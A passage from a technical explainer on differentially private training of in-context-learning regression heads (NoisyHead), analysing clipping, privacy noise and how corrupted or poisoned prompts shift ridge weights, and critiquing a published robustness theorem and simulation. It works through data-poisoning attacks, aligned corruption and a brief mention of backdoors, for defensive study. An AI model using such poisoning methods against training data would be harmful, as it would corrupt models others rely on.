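| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.00006 | 0.0040 |
| 7 | 0.00006 | 0.00020 | 0.00026 |
| 20 | about 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

The best choice is 7 steps. With only 1,000 prompts, the noise variance is 10,000 times larger, the best choice is 2 steps, and the error is about 0.20. The best T grows only logarithmically with N, because each extra step removes a fixed share of the descent error.

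Bonnerjee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.8, the error was lowest at about 140 steps and rose with further training. The best number of steps depends on the step size and on how strongly the loss curves, so 140 isn't a general recommendation. A user who picks T by comparing errors on private prompts also leaks some information about those prompts, and the formula for σ does not account for that leak.

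### The cost of privacy in low and high dimension

Bonnerjee and colleagues separately analyse the error that privacy adds in low and high dimensions. The formula for σ shows why dimension matters so much.

Suppose first that d is fixed and N grows. Δ shrinks as 1/N, and T needs to grow only logarithmically, so the squared error from the privacy noise is of order 1/(N²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The ordinary sampling error of a regression is of order 1/N. Doubling the number of prompts therefore halves the sampling error but cuts the error from the noise to about a quarter, so with enough prompts the noise adds little to the sampling error.

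High dimension is much harder. Choose units in which each entry of Z is of size about 1 and so are the responses. Z has d² entries, so its length is about d, and G must be about d to leave ordinary prompts alone. Weights of total length about 1 are enough to produce predictions of size 1, so R and C can stay near 1. Then G(C + RG) is of order d², and the noise in each weight is of order d²/(Nε). A prediction combines d² noisy weights, which gives it a variance of order

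d² × d⁴/(N²ε²) = d⁶/(N²ε²).

For this to be small, N must be well above d³/ε. By this rough count, which omits constants and logarithms, a private head would need more than a million prompts at d = 100. On clean data without noise, Lu and colleagues' head has a low error at N = 2d², or 20,000 prompts for the same d.

Part of the problem comes from the product RG, the largest prediction that the thresholds allow. In these units it is about d, while typical predictions are about 1. The algorithm has to add enough noise to cover a prompt whose summary lines up exactly with Γ, even if no such prompt exists. Raising the thresholds to avoid clipping clean data also raises the noise, so the choice of C and G affects privacy as well as robustness.

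### Does clipping or noise protect the head?

Clipping can protect the head without noise. Remove the noise from NoisyHead and run it on two training sets that differ in one prompt. Each step adds at most Δ to the gap between the two weight matrices. Because the ridge loss is bowl-shaped, a gradient step of moderate size never widens a gap that already exists, and neither does the projection. The gap after T steps is therefore at most TΔ. If the loss also has a curvature of at least κ in every direction, each step shrinks the old gap by a factor of 1 − η₀κ, and the gap never exceeds

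Δ/(η₀κ) = 2G(C + RG)/(κN).

In the one-weight example with 1,000 prompts, κ is about 1 and the limit is 0.054. The actual damage is smaller: adding the worst prompt possible after clipping, Z = 3 and y = −3, lowers the weight from 1 to 0.982. The prompt recorded in the wrong units, which had pulled the weight down to 0.011, now does no harm because clipping turns it into Z = 3 and y = 3, which happens to agree exactly with the clean weight.

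Noise cannot limit the damage without clipping. If one prompt can shift the weights by any amount, no finite amount of noise can hide the shift, and adding noise doesn't repair the corrupted weights. Noise also makes predictions worse on average when the data is clean. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the best private run has an expected squared error of about 0.20, while the worst clipped prompt causes a squared error of about 0.0003. Someone who wants accurate predictions and doesn't need privacy would do better to clip without adding noise.

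Noise helps hide whether a particular prompt was in the training data. Without it, a person who knows all the other prompts can train with and without a suspected prompt and see which result matches the released weights. Noise can also hinder an attacker who needs a small, precise change to Γ, such as a backdoor. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) pursues this idea by deriving guarantees against backdoors from privacy.

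Running NoisyHead with the same thresholds but no noise could separate the two effects. In the April 2025 version of their paper, Bonnerjee and colleagues compare only ordinary ridge regression and the full NoisyHead, so their simulations can't show how much of the protection comes from clipping and how much from noise. The bounds above suggest that clipping and projection provide most of it, at least against a single corrupted prompt.

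### What privacy guarantees against an attacker

Differential privacy gives a robustness guarantee of its own, which holds for any differentially private learner, regardless of its internal design. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives this guarantee for an attacker who can change, add or delete up to k training items. The attacker knows the whole training set and the algorithm, but not the learner's random noise.

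They measure success by an attack cost, a non-negative number that is small when the trained model is close to what the attacker wants. It could be the squared distance between the learned weights and the attacker's target weights. Because training is random, the attacker tries to lower the expected cost J. If the learner is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) J(clean).

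The proof changes one item at a time. For any level a, privacy implies that one change can lower the probability that the cost exceeds a by at most a factor of e^ε. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all a, so one change can lower it by at most the same factor. Repeating the argument shows that k changes can lower it by at most a factor of e^(kε).

With ε = 0.5 and k = 1, the factor e^(−0.5) is about 0.61, so one altered item can lower the attacker's expected cost by at most 39 per cent. With k = 10, the factor is e^(−5), or about 0.0067, and the guarantee permits a fall of more than 99 per cent. An attacker must change at least two items to halve the cost and at least ten to reduce it a hundredfold. These counts do not depend on the size of the training set, so the guarantee offers almost no protection once ten prompts out of 20,000, or 0.05 per cent of the data,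 are altered.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who only wants to make predictions worse. Corrupting k items can raise the expected loss by at most a factor of e^(kε), which at ε = 0.5 is 1.65 for one item and 148 for ten. This limit is relative to the private learner's expected loss when trained on clean data, which includes the damage from the noise. With very strong privacy, an attacker may be unable to make predictions much worse because the noise has already made them bad.

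The clipping bound is more useful when several prompts are corrupted, because it grows in proportion to their number, k, while the privacy factor e^(kε) grows exponentially. In the one-weight example without noise, adding ten copies of the worst prompt lowers the weight from 1 to 0.835, and adding a hundred lowers it to about 0.05. Clipping's protection is therefore limited too, but the weight declines much more gradually than e^(kε) would allow.

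### What changes when δ is positive

NoisyHead uses Gaussian noise and so has δ > 0, which weakens the result in two ways. The attack cost must now have an upper limit M. Otherwise the small probability δ, in which the e^ε comparison can fail, could carry an enormous cost. Ma and colleagues show that the expected cost then satisfies

J(poisoned) ≥ max{ e^(−kε)(J(clean) + a) − a, 0 }, with a = Mδ/(e^ε − 1).

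The second weakness is that the right-hand side can reach zero. When it does, the guarantee no longer rules out complete success for the attacker. If δ = 0 and the clean cost is positive, the guarantee rules it out for any finite k.

For small k, this lower limit is only slightly weaker than the one for δ = 0. If ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the clean cost is half of its maximum, the limit with ten altered items is 0.67 per cent of the clean cost, almost the same as with δ = 0. With 21 altered items, the limit falls to zero, but this matters little in practice because even δ = 0 would guarantee only about 0.003 per cent of the clean cost.

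NoisyHead's last projection helps meet the requirement of a bounded cost. It keeps ‖Γ‖ at most R, so the prediction for a fixed test prompt is at most R‖Z‖ in size, and the squared error on any fixed test set is bounded. Ordinary ridge regression with added noise has no such limit on its weights.

### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to test how well private learners resist poisoning in practice. Their method selects the k items that seem most influential, then adjusts their values by gradient descent on the expected attack cost, averaging over simulated draws of the learner's noise. After each adjustment, it moves the values back into the allowed range so that they are not easy to spot.

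They attacked two kinds of private ridge regression: objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the loss before minimising it, and output perturbation, which adds noise to the finished weights. The learner had to predict a wine's quality score from 11 chemical features, using data on 1,598 red wines. The attacker wanted one of the worst wines to receive the highest possible score. At ε = 1, poisoning 100 wines, about 6 per cent of the data, effectively reduced the attack cost for both learners.

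These learners had much in common with NoisyHead. Feature vectors had length at most 1, responses lay between −1 and 1, and the fit restricted the weights to a ball of radius 2. The attack succeeded despite these bounds and the added noise, using only corrupted values within the allowed ranges. The theorem guaranteed no meaningful protection at that level, since its factor of e^(−100) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even with 20 poisoned items, the fewest in this series, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

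The attacks also worked on private logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker tried to make the model classify a small cluster of patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal, and succeeded against both kinds of noise at ε = 0.1. In a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, poisoning 10 of the 317 items brought the attacker only slightly closer to its goal. When the attacker tried to raise the loss on a test set, the expected loss was 0.60 with 10 poisoned items and 1.79 with all of them poisoned. With 100 poisoned items, the attack became more effective as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

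In every experiment, the attacks did less damage than the theorem permits. Ma and colleagues suggest that the theorem may be loose because it does not account for how the learner works, or that better attacks may exist. The clipping bound supports the first explanation for learners with bounded data, because it uses facts about the regression that the general theorem leaves out. However, the experiments did not test the same learners without noise, so they also do not measure the separate effect of noise.

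### When private algorithms are robust, and the reverse

Later theorists asked when privacy gives the kind of robustness that statisticians usually want, which is accuracy despite a fixed fraction of corrupted data. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, answer in terms of how rarely the private algorithm fails. Suppose that on clean data it gives a good result except with probability β. After k corrupted items, the probability of a bad result is at most about

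e^(kε)(β + kδ).

The proof again changes one item at a time. If ε = 0.5, δ = 0 and the failure probability on clean data, β, is one in a million, the failure probability is at most about 0.00015 after 10 corrupted items and at most about 0.02 after 20. With the same ε and δ, an algorithm that fails on one in ten clean runs gets no useful guarantee beyond four corrupted items.

Tolerating a constant fraction of corrupted data requires both β and δ to be exponentially small in the size of the dataset. Georgiev and Hopkins note that δ is usually far larger. With ε = 0.5, β = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit for 10 corrupted items is about 0.015, but for 20 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. For an algorithm like NoisyHead with a conventional δ, this theorem covers on the order of log(1/δ)/ε corrupted prompts, or roughly 20 in this case, regardless of the training set's size.

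They also point out that repetition does not solve the problem. Running an ordinary randomised algorithm many times and keeping the most common answer can make failure rare, but each run of a private algorithm uses up more of the privacy budget. Many optimal private methods for basic statistical problems achieve very small failure probabilities by other means, and are therefore robust without any extra design.

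Privacy and robustness match more closely in low dimension. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) proves that the best possible error of an ε-private estimator is essentially the best possible error when an adversary can corrupt about 1/ε data points, with a factor of log n in the precise count. At ε = 0.5, that is only a handful of points. The paper notes that private estimators usually operate where 1/ε is much smaller than n, so their privacy does not protect them when a constant fraction of the data is corrupted.

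Their proof includes a method for turning any robust estimator into a private one. For each possible answer, the method counts how many data points would have to change for the robust estimator to return that answer. It then releases an answer at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the count rises. Changing one data point alters each count by at most one, which gives privacy. If the estimator is robust, answers far from the truth require many changes, so the method is unlikely to release them. NoisyHead instead puts bounds around an estimator that is not itself robust.

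Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) independently found essentially the same conversion in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*. Counting the necessary changes can take exponential time, but they made it efficient for estimating the mean and covariance of Gaussian data, and they expect the same to be possible for linear regression. Their estimators are also robust to a nearly optimal fraction of corrupted points. The researchers describe their results as hinting that robustness and privacy are equivalent for well-behaved problems, with exceptions. For example, when error is measured as the largest error in any coordinate of a mean, the general conversion requires more data than a private estimator needs.

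More recent papers use these conversions as standard tools. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies them to deciding which of two distributions produced a dataset. Here too, a private test yields one that withstands on the order of 1/ε corrupted points. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses the conversion from privacy to robustness to show what efficient private algorithms cannot do.

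Asi and colleagues' method for converting robust estimators into private ones adds an error of order D/(nε), ignoring logarithmic factors, in a Gaussian linear regression with D weights. A head has D = d² weights, so if the same rate held for prompt summaries, which are not Gaussian, N would need to be well above d²/ε. The rough count for NoisyHead was d³/ε. The extra factor of d arises because NoisyHead allows for residuals as large as C + RG, although typical ones are much smaller. Asi and colleagues' method avoids that factor but has no known efficient implementation for this problem, whereas NoisyHead needs only ordinary gradient steps.

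## What has been proved and measured about NoisyHead's robustness?

The evidence for NoisyHead's robustness is mainly one theorem and one simulation. In their abstract, Bonnerjee and colleagues call the algorithm "robust to adversarial perturbations of training prompts, unlike standard ridge regression". The one-point shift formula and the clipping bound suggest that this is right about both NoisyHead and ridge regression, at least for a single corrupted prompt. The theorem and the simulation support the claim less well. The theorem's bound for NoisyHead is so loose that it would hold for any number of corrupted prompts. The simulation uses such a large attack that, in exact arithmetic, ridge regression should already have stopped getting worse.

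This section uses the theorem and settings from the April 2025 version of the paper. Bonnerjee and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and that version may differ. The numerical checks are calculations from the 2025 settings, not results from the paper.

### The attack and the two bounds

In Theorem 5.1, the adversary picks one training prompt at random and adds μ to its features and α to its responses. The other prompts stay clean. In the small prompt used earlier, μ = 1 and α = 10 turn the pairs into (2, 13), (3, 14) and (0, 9) and the query into 6. The prompt summary Z rises from 20 to 6 × 68/3 = 136. With α = 1,000, it rises to about 10,000.

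When α is large, the corrupted Z grows roughly as αμ², so its squared length grows as α²μ⁴. This squared length determines how strongly the corrupted prompt influences the fit relative to the clean data and the penalty.

The theorem's conditions compare α²μ⁴ with NLλ, where λ is again the penalty per prompt, and also require λ > C²/L. The theorem then gives two bounds:

- For NoisyHead, the squared change caused by the corrupted prompt is at most of order N/L², multiplied by logarithmic factors.
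- For ordinary ridge regression, there is a lower bound on the distance between the weights fitted with and without the corruption, which the proof carries over to predictions.

The proof is meant to separate the two methods with an upper bound for one and a lower bound for the other. This is a good approach, but both halves of the proof have gaps.

### Why the NoisyHead bound says little about one prompt

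NoisyHead projects its weights into a ball of radius R, whether it trains on the clean prompts or the corrupted set. Any two points in that ball are at most 2R apart, so the predictions from the two training runs differ by at most 2RG for a summary of length G. The proof uses no other fact about how the corrupted prompt affects training.

This argument would work just as well if the adversary rewrote all N prompts or if someone replaced the training set with random numbers, because the projection would still keep the weights in the ball. The bound is valid for one corrupted prompt, but it gives no reason to expect one to do less harm than 5,000.

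It also doesn't show that the head predicts well. A head with R = 0 always predicts zero, so no corrupted prompt can change its predictions. A useful guarantee would need to bound the error after corruption, or at least bound both the change in predictions and the clean error.

The factor N in N/L² is another sign of the problem. With one corrupted prompt, more clean prompts should reduce the damage, but this bound gets worse as N grows. The earlier bound for clipping without noise, 2G(C + RG)/(κN), does shrink as N grows. For an exact ridge fit, C/(2√λ) can take the place of R, because clipped responses keep the weights within that length, and the curvature κ is at least λ. The weights can therefore move by at most

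2G(C + GC/(2√λ))/(λN).

This limit doesn't cover the noise in the full NoisyHead, but it shows that a short proof can give a much stronger statement about clipping.

### When N/L² becomes small, and what that costs

N/L² goes to zero when the prompt length L grows faster than the square root of the number of prompts N. With 5,000 prompts of 500 pairs, it is only 0.02, but it need not shrink in larger problems. In the regime that Lu and colleagues analyse, N grows in proportion to d² and L in proportion to d, where d is the number of features. N/L² then approaches a constant, and the logarithmic factors make the bound grow.

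Those factors matter at ordinary sizes too. The expression in the proof is of order

C⁶N/(λ²L²),

which reduces to N/L² only if C⁶ counts as a logarithmic factor and λ is of order 1. In the simulation C is about 5.5, so C⁶ is about 27,000. Even with λ = 1, the expression is about 540 rather than 0.02.

The theorem also holds for smaller penalties, but the bound is then much worse. At the smallest permitted value, λ = C²/L, the L's cancel and the expression becomes C²N, which doesn't shrink as prompts get longer.

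A large λ has its own cost, which depends on the size of the prompt summaries. In the simulation's scaling, each feature has variance 1/d, each entry of the task vector w has variance 1, and a noiseless response has variance 1. For long prompts, the average of yᵢxᵢ is close to w/d. An entry of Z multiplies an entry of that average by a feature of the query, so its mean square is about

(1/d²) × (1/d) = 1/d³.

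For d = 5, this is 0.008. A ridge penalty of λ then shrinks the weights to 0.008/(0.008 + λ) of their unpenalised size. The squared error on clean, noiseless prompts is about the square of one minus that fraction. The table compares this error with the theorem's bound, leaving out its constants, and with the one-prompt bound for clipping without noise. It uses the simulation's N, L and C and sets G = 1, which is roughly twice the typical length of Z.

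| Penalty λ | Share of weight size kept | Clean squared error | Theorem's bound on squared change | One-prompt bound on squared change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 0.31 | 5,400,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.06 | 12% | 0.78 | 150,000 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.98 | 540 | 0.00001 |

A head that always predicts zero has a squared error of 1. With λ = 1, the trained head is barely better than that, even with perfect data, and the theorem's bound on the squared change is still several hundred. The theorem does not apply to the first row, because λ = 0.01 is below C²/L.

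The penalty λ would have to be about 23 to bring the theorem's expression down to 1 at these values of N and L, and the weights would then shrink to about 0.03 per cent of their size. A smaller penalty could achieve the same bound with longer prompts, but one that halves the weights (λ = 0.008) would require about 1.5 million pairs in each prompt.

Adding features shrinks the weights further if the scaling stays the same. At d = 10, the mean square of an entry of Z falls to 0.001, so λ = 1 shrinks the weights to about 0.1 per cent of their unpenalised size. Scaling Z up would make a penalty of 1 milder, but the threshold G and the constants in the bound would also have to change.

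The bound is loose because it ignores how many prompts the adversary changed. Asymptotic theorems often have poor constants, but improving them wouldn't fix this. A loose bound doesn't mean that the algorithm performs badly.

### From ridge weights to ridge predictions

For ordinary ridge regression, the theorem needs to show that corruption can do real harm, which doesn't follow immediately from a lower bound on the distance between two weight matrices. If the matrices differ by ΔΓ, the prediction for a test prompt with summary Z changes by ⟨ΔΓ, Z⟩, which is zero whenever Z is orthogonal to ΔΓ. One corrupted prompt can therefore change the weights greatly in a single direction without affecting predictions for those test prompts.

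An average over test prompts repairs part of the argument. Since the entries of Z are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of about 1/d³, the mean squared change in predictions is about

‖ΔΓ‖²/d³.

A large distance between the weights implies a large average change in the predictions, but the squared distance is scaled by a factor of 1/d³. With d = 5, a squared distance of 125 produces a mean squared change of about 1. This lower bound applies to the average change and does not hold for every individual prompt.

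Corruption can change predictions without increasing their error. A large penalty makes the clean weights too small, so a corrupted prompt that happens to enlarge them in the right direction can improve predictions. This is unlikely to protect ridge regression from an unlimited attack, but it matters when the change in predictions is moderate.

The definition of the attack also differs from the proof in an important way. It adds α only to the L responses in the context (the example pairs), whereas the proof assumes that α also shifts the query's response, which is the target of the pretraining regression.

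If the query's response stays clean, this attack can do only limited damage to ridge regression. The earlier limit on the length of ridge weights is ‖y‖/(2√(Nλ)) here, where y contains only the query responses. With N = 5,000, λ = 0.01 and responses of typical size 1, the limit is 70.7/14.1, or about 5. It doesn't depend on Z, so it holds for any α and μ. The clean ridge weights also have a length of about 5, so the clean and corrupted weights are at most about 10 apart, and the mean squared change in predictions is at most about 0.8.

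If the adversary also shifts the query's response, this limit grows in proportion to α and no longer rules out severe damage. Any claim that the ridge error can grow arbitrarily large therefore depends on the extra shift in the proof.

The proof also has a smaller problem. One line divides the effect of the constant shift by L, but the average of L copies of a number is that number, so the division shouldn't be there. It understates the corrupted summary by a factor of L, which affects the point at which the attack stops being a small disturbance and starts to dominate the fit.

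### The simulation and its settings

Bonnerjee and colleagues tested the claim with N = 5,000 training prompts, L = 500 pairs per prompt and d = 5 features. They set λ = 0.01 and the privacy parameter ε = 0.5. They altered one prompt, using a response shift of α = cN^p, with c equal to 2 or 4 and p between 2 and 2.1. They evaluated the heads on 500 test prompts over 500 trials. The error of ordinary ridge regression grew with the size of the attack. Bonnerjee and colleagues present the simulation as evidence that NoisyHead, unlike ridge regression, is robust.

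The attack's α ranges from 2 × 5,000², or 50 million, to about 230 million, while ordinary responses are about 1. The simulation therefore covers less than a fivefold range of α and omits all sizes between an ordinary response and 50 million.

The simulation's settings are also far from the theorem's. C²/L is about 0.06, six times λ, so the condition λ > C²/L fails. With a feature shift μ of about 1, the corrupted prompt's α²μ⁴ is at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵, about a hundred billion times NLλ, which is 25,000.

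At such sizes, ridge regression should follow the corrupted prompt almost exactly in one direction and hardly change in the others. Its damage has then levelled off. Suppose that μ = 1 applies to each of the five features. The shifted query has a squared length of about 6 and the average shifted example has one of about 5, so the squared length of the corrupted Z is about 30α². The clean data and the penalty together contribute about

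5,000 × (0.008 + 0.01) = 90

in every direction. The clean fit has a weight of about 2.0 along the direction of the corrupted Z. If the adversary shifts the query's response too, the one-point formula gives a new weight in that direction of about

(90 × 2.0 + √30 α²)/(90 + 30α²).

The weight is about 0.24 at α = 10 and 0.18 at both α = 100 and α = 50 million. It levels off because raising α increases the response and the prompt summary in the same proportion, so the same weight still fits them. If the query's response stays clean, the weight instead approaches zero as α grows.

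The resulting damage is modest. On noiseless test prompts, the squared error should rise from about 0.31 to about 0.41 if the query's response shifts, or to about 0.42 if it doesn't. The error should be the same to many decimal places across the simulation's range of α, so the growing ridge error that Bonnerjee and colleagues report needs another explanation.

### How much did NoisyHead learn?

NoisyHead's side of the comparison has a different problem. The simulation's settings give about nine steps with a step size of about 0.28. Along each direction of the clean loss, the curvature is about 0.018, so one step closes only about 0.5 per cent of the distance to the ridge solution:

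0.28 × 0.018 = 0.005.

After nine steps from Γ = 0, a head without noise would have covered about 4 per cent of the distance to the finished ridge solution. Its squared error on clean, noiseless prompts would be about 0.96, compared with 0.31 for the finished solution and 1 for a head that always predicts zero. It would have learned little from the 4,999 clean prompts, and one corrupted prompt could hardly change it. With G = 1, clipping would keep one replaced prompt from changing the length of Γ by more than about 0.006 over all nine steps.

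The projection would have no effect in this noise-free run. It keeps the weights inside a ball whose radius R is about 9,300 under these settings, while the clean ridge weights have a length of only about 5. The theorem's argument for NoisyHead relies entirely on this ball, but the weights wouldn't come near its edge. The protection would come from clipping the corrupted prompt and taking very few steps.

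Such a large radius would also require a lot of privacy noise. If G were only 0.5, close to the length of a typical prompt summary, and δ were 10⁻⁵, the noise formula would give a standard deviation of about 25 per weight at each step. After nine steps, the noise alone would produce a mean squared prediction error of about 1,100, which would make the effect of an attack on one prompt hard to see. If the code used a smaller radius or less noise, the error would be smaller, but the experiment would then differ from the theorem's algorithm in another respect.

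A clean baseline would help to separate these possibilities. If NoisyHead's error is the same with and without the attack but larger than the error from predicting zero, its stability has little practical value. The same stability would be much more impressive if its clean error were close to that of ridge regression.

### Rounding error as a possible explanation for the ridge result

Rounding error could make the computed ridge error grow even though the exact solution levels off. A program typically finds Γ by building the penalised second-moment matrix A and solving a linear system. The condition number of A, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, limits how much solving the system can magnify small relative errors in the numbers.

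Here the largest eigenvalue, about 30α², comes from the corrupted prompt, and the smallest, about 90, comes from the clean data and penalty. Their ratio, the condition number, is about 8 × 10¹⁴ at the smallest α in the simulation and about 2 × 10¹⁶ at the largest. Standard double-precision arithmetic stores about 16 significant digits, so a relative rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ could become an error of about 10 per cent in the weights at the smallest α, and an error larger than the weights themselves at the largest.

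The program starts losing information when it adds the prompts together, before it solves the equations. The clean prompts and penalty contribute about 90 to each diagonal entry of A, and the corrupted prompt adds about 3 × 10¹⁵ to a typical entry. Near that value, consecutive double-precision numbers are 0.5 apart, so most of the information in the 90 survives. At the largest α, the typical addition is about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ and consecutive numbers are 8 apart, so the program records the clean contribution only roughly. Dividing the matrix by N wouldn't restore the lost digits.

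Single precision, which stores only about seven digits, would be much worse. Near 3 × 10¹⁵, consecutive single-precision numbers are about 270 million apart, so the clean contribution would disappear completely from a typical entry. Because many machine-learning libraries use single precision by default, the choice of number format could change the reported result considerably.

This explanation fits the simulation results, because the rounding problem worsens over the range of α that Bonnerjee and colleagues tested, but it isn't established. Their code may apply the attack differently from the written definition, for example by changing the query's response without making Z equally large. In that case the exact ridge error could grow with α.

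Tests using the code could distinguish these explanations. If rounding caused the error to grow, repeating the ridge calculation with 30 or more digits would flatten the error curve. Another test would be to solve the least-squares problem directly from the prompt summaries, without first building A. This replaces the condition number with its square root, which is about 30 million to 130 million here, and would leave roughly eight reliable digits in double precision. If the curve still rose, the next step would be to check how the code altered the query.

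Even if rounding is the cause, clipping helped with a real computational problem. NoisyHead shortens the corrupted summary before adding it to the gradient, so the clean prompts' contribution isn't rounded away when it is added to a number in the quadrillions. But higher precision or a better solver would fix this without clipping or private training.

### A simpler attack that does break ridge regression

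The large feature shift makes the attack less effective against an exact ridge fit. With μ = 0 and every response shifted, including the query's, Z grows much more slowly with α because the average feature over 500 pairs has a length of only about 0.045. The corrupted Z therefore has a length of about 0.045α, while the query's response is about α. As α grows, the fitted weight along that direction approaches about 22, compared with 0.18 under the large feature shift. The mean squared change in predictions also levels off, at about 4.

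Changing only the query's response is far more damaging. A typical clean prompt has a summary of length 0.45. Leave that summary alone and add 50 million to the query's response. The one-point formula then moves the ridge weights by about

0.45 × 50,000,000/90 = 250,000,

and the mean squared change in predictions is about 500 million. This damage never levels off. Because the attack doesn't enlarge Z, it doesn't create a badly conditioned matrix either. Rounding error would therefore be a much less plausible explanation for any damage in a simulation of this attack.

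With a clipping threshold of C = 5.5, the algorithm replaces the corrupted response of about 50 million with 5.5, which reduces the shift in the ridge weights to about 0.03. A simulation that varied the query's response from 1 to 50 million would test the abstract's claim on an attack that has been shown to defeat ridge regression.

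## What damage can corrupted data do inside the clipping range?

Corrupted data inside the clipping range can ruin a regression if there is enough of it. Clipping limits how far each point can move the fit, but many points that shift it in the same direction can add up to a large change. After clipping, the false response of 50 million could move the ridge weights by only about 0.03. A hundred prompts with the same summary and the same false response, 2 per cent of that training set, could move them by about 2. The clean weights have a length of about 5.

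### How the damage grows in one dimension

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the clean data have slope 1 and x has unit variance. We now clip both x and y at 3, and ignore noise, the penalty and the few clean values beyond 3. The least-squares slope is then the average of xy divided by the average of x².

Now suppose that a fraction η of all the points sit at (3, −3), which is just inside the thresholds. A clean point adds 1 to each average on average, whereas a corrupted point adds −9 to the first and 9 to the second. This gives

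slope = (1 − η − 9η)/(1 − η + 9η).

| Corrupted fraction η | Slope | Squared error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | −0.38 | 1.92 |

With 10 per cent of the data corrupted, the model always predicts zero. With 20 per cent corrupted, its predictions have the wrong sign, which is worse than predicting zero. Clipping at 3 changes none of the corrupted points.

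Clipping still greatly increases the number of corrupted points an attack needs. Among 1,000 clean points, the single unclipped point (1, −1,000) was enough to bring the slope down to 0. With both thresholds at 3, the same result takes 111 points at (3, −3). No other position inside the thresholds does more harm until corrupted points make up a quarter of the data. Beyond that, points with a somewhat smaller x do more harm.

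The slope falls by 18η/(1 + 8η), which is close to 18η when η is small. The 18 is the corrupted point's predictor, 3, times the size of its residual, 6. The drop grows more slowly as η increases because the corrupted points also raise the average of x², which makes the slope harder to move. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) derives the same shape for kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that fits curves by measuring how similar points are. In that setting, m copies of one poisoned point have a joint pull of m/(nλ + km), where k is the point's similarity to itself. The pull grows almost in proportion to m at first and levels off once km is much larger than nλ.

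At first, the extra prediction error grows more slowly than the slope's shift because it depends on the square of that shift. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. If the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum on clean data, a small poisoned fraction ε moves the weights in proportion to ε and generally raises the clean error in proportion to ε². Doubling a small poisoned fraction therefore roughly quadruples the extra error.

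This rule can fail for heavy-tailed data when the clipping threshold depends on the amount of poison. Halder and colleagues study a truncated ridge regression in which the clean data include rare, very large values and the poisoned responses grow with the threshold. A higher threshold keeps more of the clean signal but lets in more poison. With the best threshold for each ε, the extra error grows as a power of ε smaller than 2, which depends on how heavy the tails are and how much data there is. For tails in which the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t³, the power is about 1.33 with ample data and 0.6 when the number of features stays in proportion to the number of data points. Cutting the poison to a tenth then cuts the extra error by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 4 in the second, instead of 100.

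### From points to prompts

The earlier bound for one replaced prompt extends to many. Let Γ be the ridge weights fitted to clean, clipped prompts, and let an adversary replace a fraction η of those prompts. Each replacement can change the gradient at Γ by at most 2G(C + ‖Γ‖G)/N, and in the worst case these changes add up.

Because the penalty makes the loss strongly convex, with a curvature of at least λ in every direction, the corrupted weights must satisfy

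‖Γ_bad − Γ‖ ≤ 2ηG(C + ‖Γ‖G)/λ.

The bound is proportional to the corrupted fraction, and increasing N improves it only if the number of corrupted prompts grows more slowly than the total.

With a small penalty, the bound soon stops being useful as the number of corrupted prompts grows. At Bonnerjee and colleagues' simulation settings, with G = 1, the bound on the shift is 0.42 for one corrupted prompt and 21 for 50, or 1 per cent of the data. A shift of 21 would be about four times the length of the clean weights. The true shift may be much smaller, but this argument can't rule out a complete loss of accuracy. Bonnerjee and colleagues describe their method in the introduction as more stable when a fraction of prompts is corrupt, but their robustness theorem and simulation each change only one prompt.

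### Why aligned corruption and high dimension are worse

The bound assumes that all the corrupted prompts push Γ in the same direction. The sum of 100 equal pushes is 100 times as long as one push if they line up, but typically only 10 times as long if they point in random directions, because they mostly cancel.

Aligned corruption is also more effective in high dimensions. The clean summaries are spread over all d² directions in which Γ can vary, so each direction gets only about 1/d² of their total squared length. Corrupted summaries can all lie along one direction. At d = 100, one corrupted summary of ordinary length for every 10,000 clean prompts is enough to match the clean data's total squared length in that direction.

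Most test prompts depend very little on any single direction, so an attacker who wants to spoil predictions in general has to target all the directions that matter. With uncorrelated features of equal variance, the clean Γ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and only its d diagonal entries matter. Suppose d = 100, the penalty is negligible, and there are many more prompts than weights. Suppose also that G is the typical length of a clean summary and C is three times the typical response. The attacker adds corrupted prompts equal to 1 per cent of the clean ones, divided evenly among the diagonal entries, each with a summary of length G and a response of −C.

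In each of those 100 directions, the corrupted summaries now have as much squared length as the clean ones. The new weight is therefore halfway between the clean weight and the weight that would fit the corrupted prompts exactly, which is −0.3 times the clean one. That leaves

(1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35

of the clean weight, and a squared error of about 0.42 on clean prompts, where always predicting zero gives 1.

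Scattered corruption does far less damage. Suppose the same number of bad prompts have ordinary, randomly oriented summaries, and the attacker controls only their responses, setting them to the worst values in range. The weights then keep about 97 per cent of their size, and the squared error is about 0.001. Both attacks stay within the same thresholds, so the thresholds and the corrupted fraction don't determine the damage on their own.

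### Bounding the damage in advance

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a way to estimate the worst damage that any attack could do within a given range. The defender chooses a set of allowed pairs (x, y), called the feasible set, deletes every training point outside it, and trains on the rest. One of the paper's feasible sets keeps points within a fixed distance of the centre of their class. Another limits only a point's position along the line between the two class centres.

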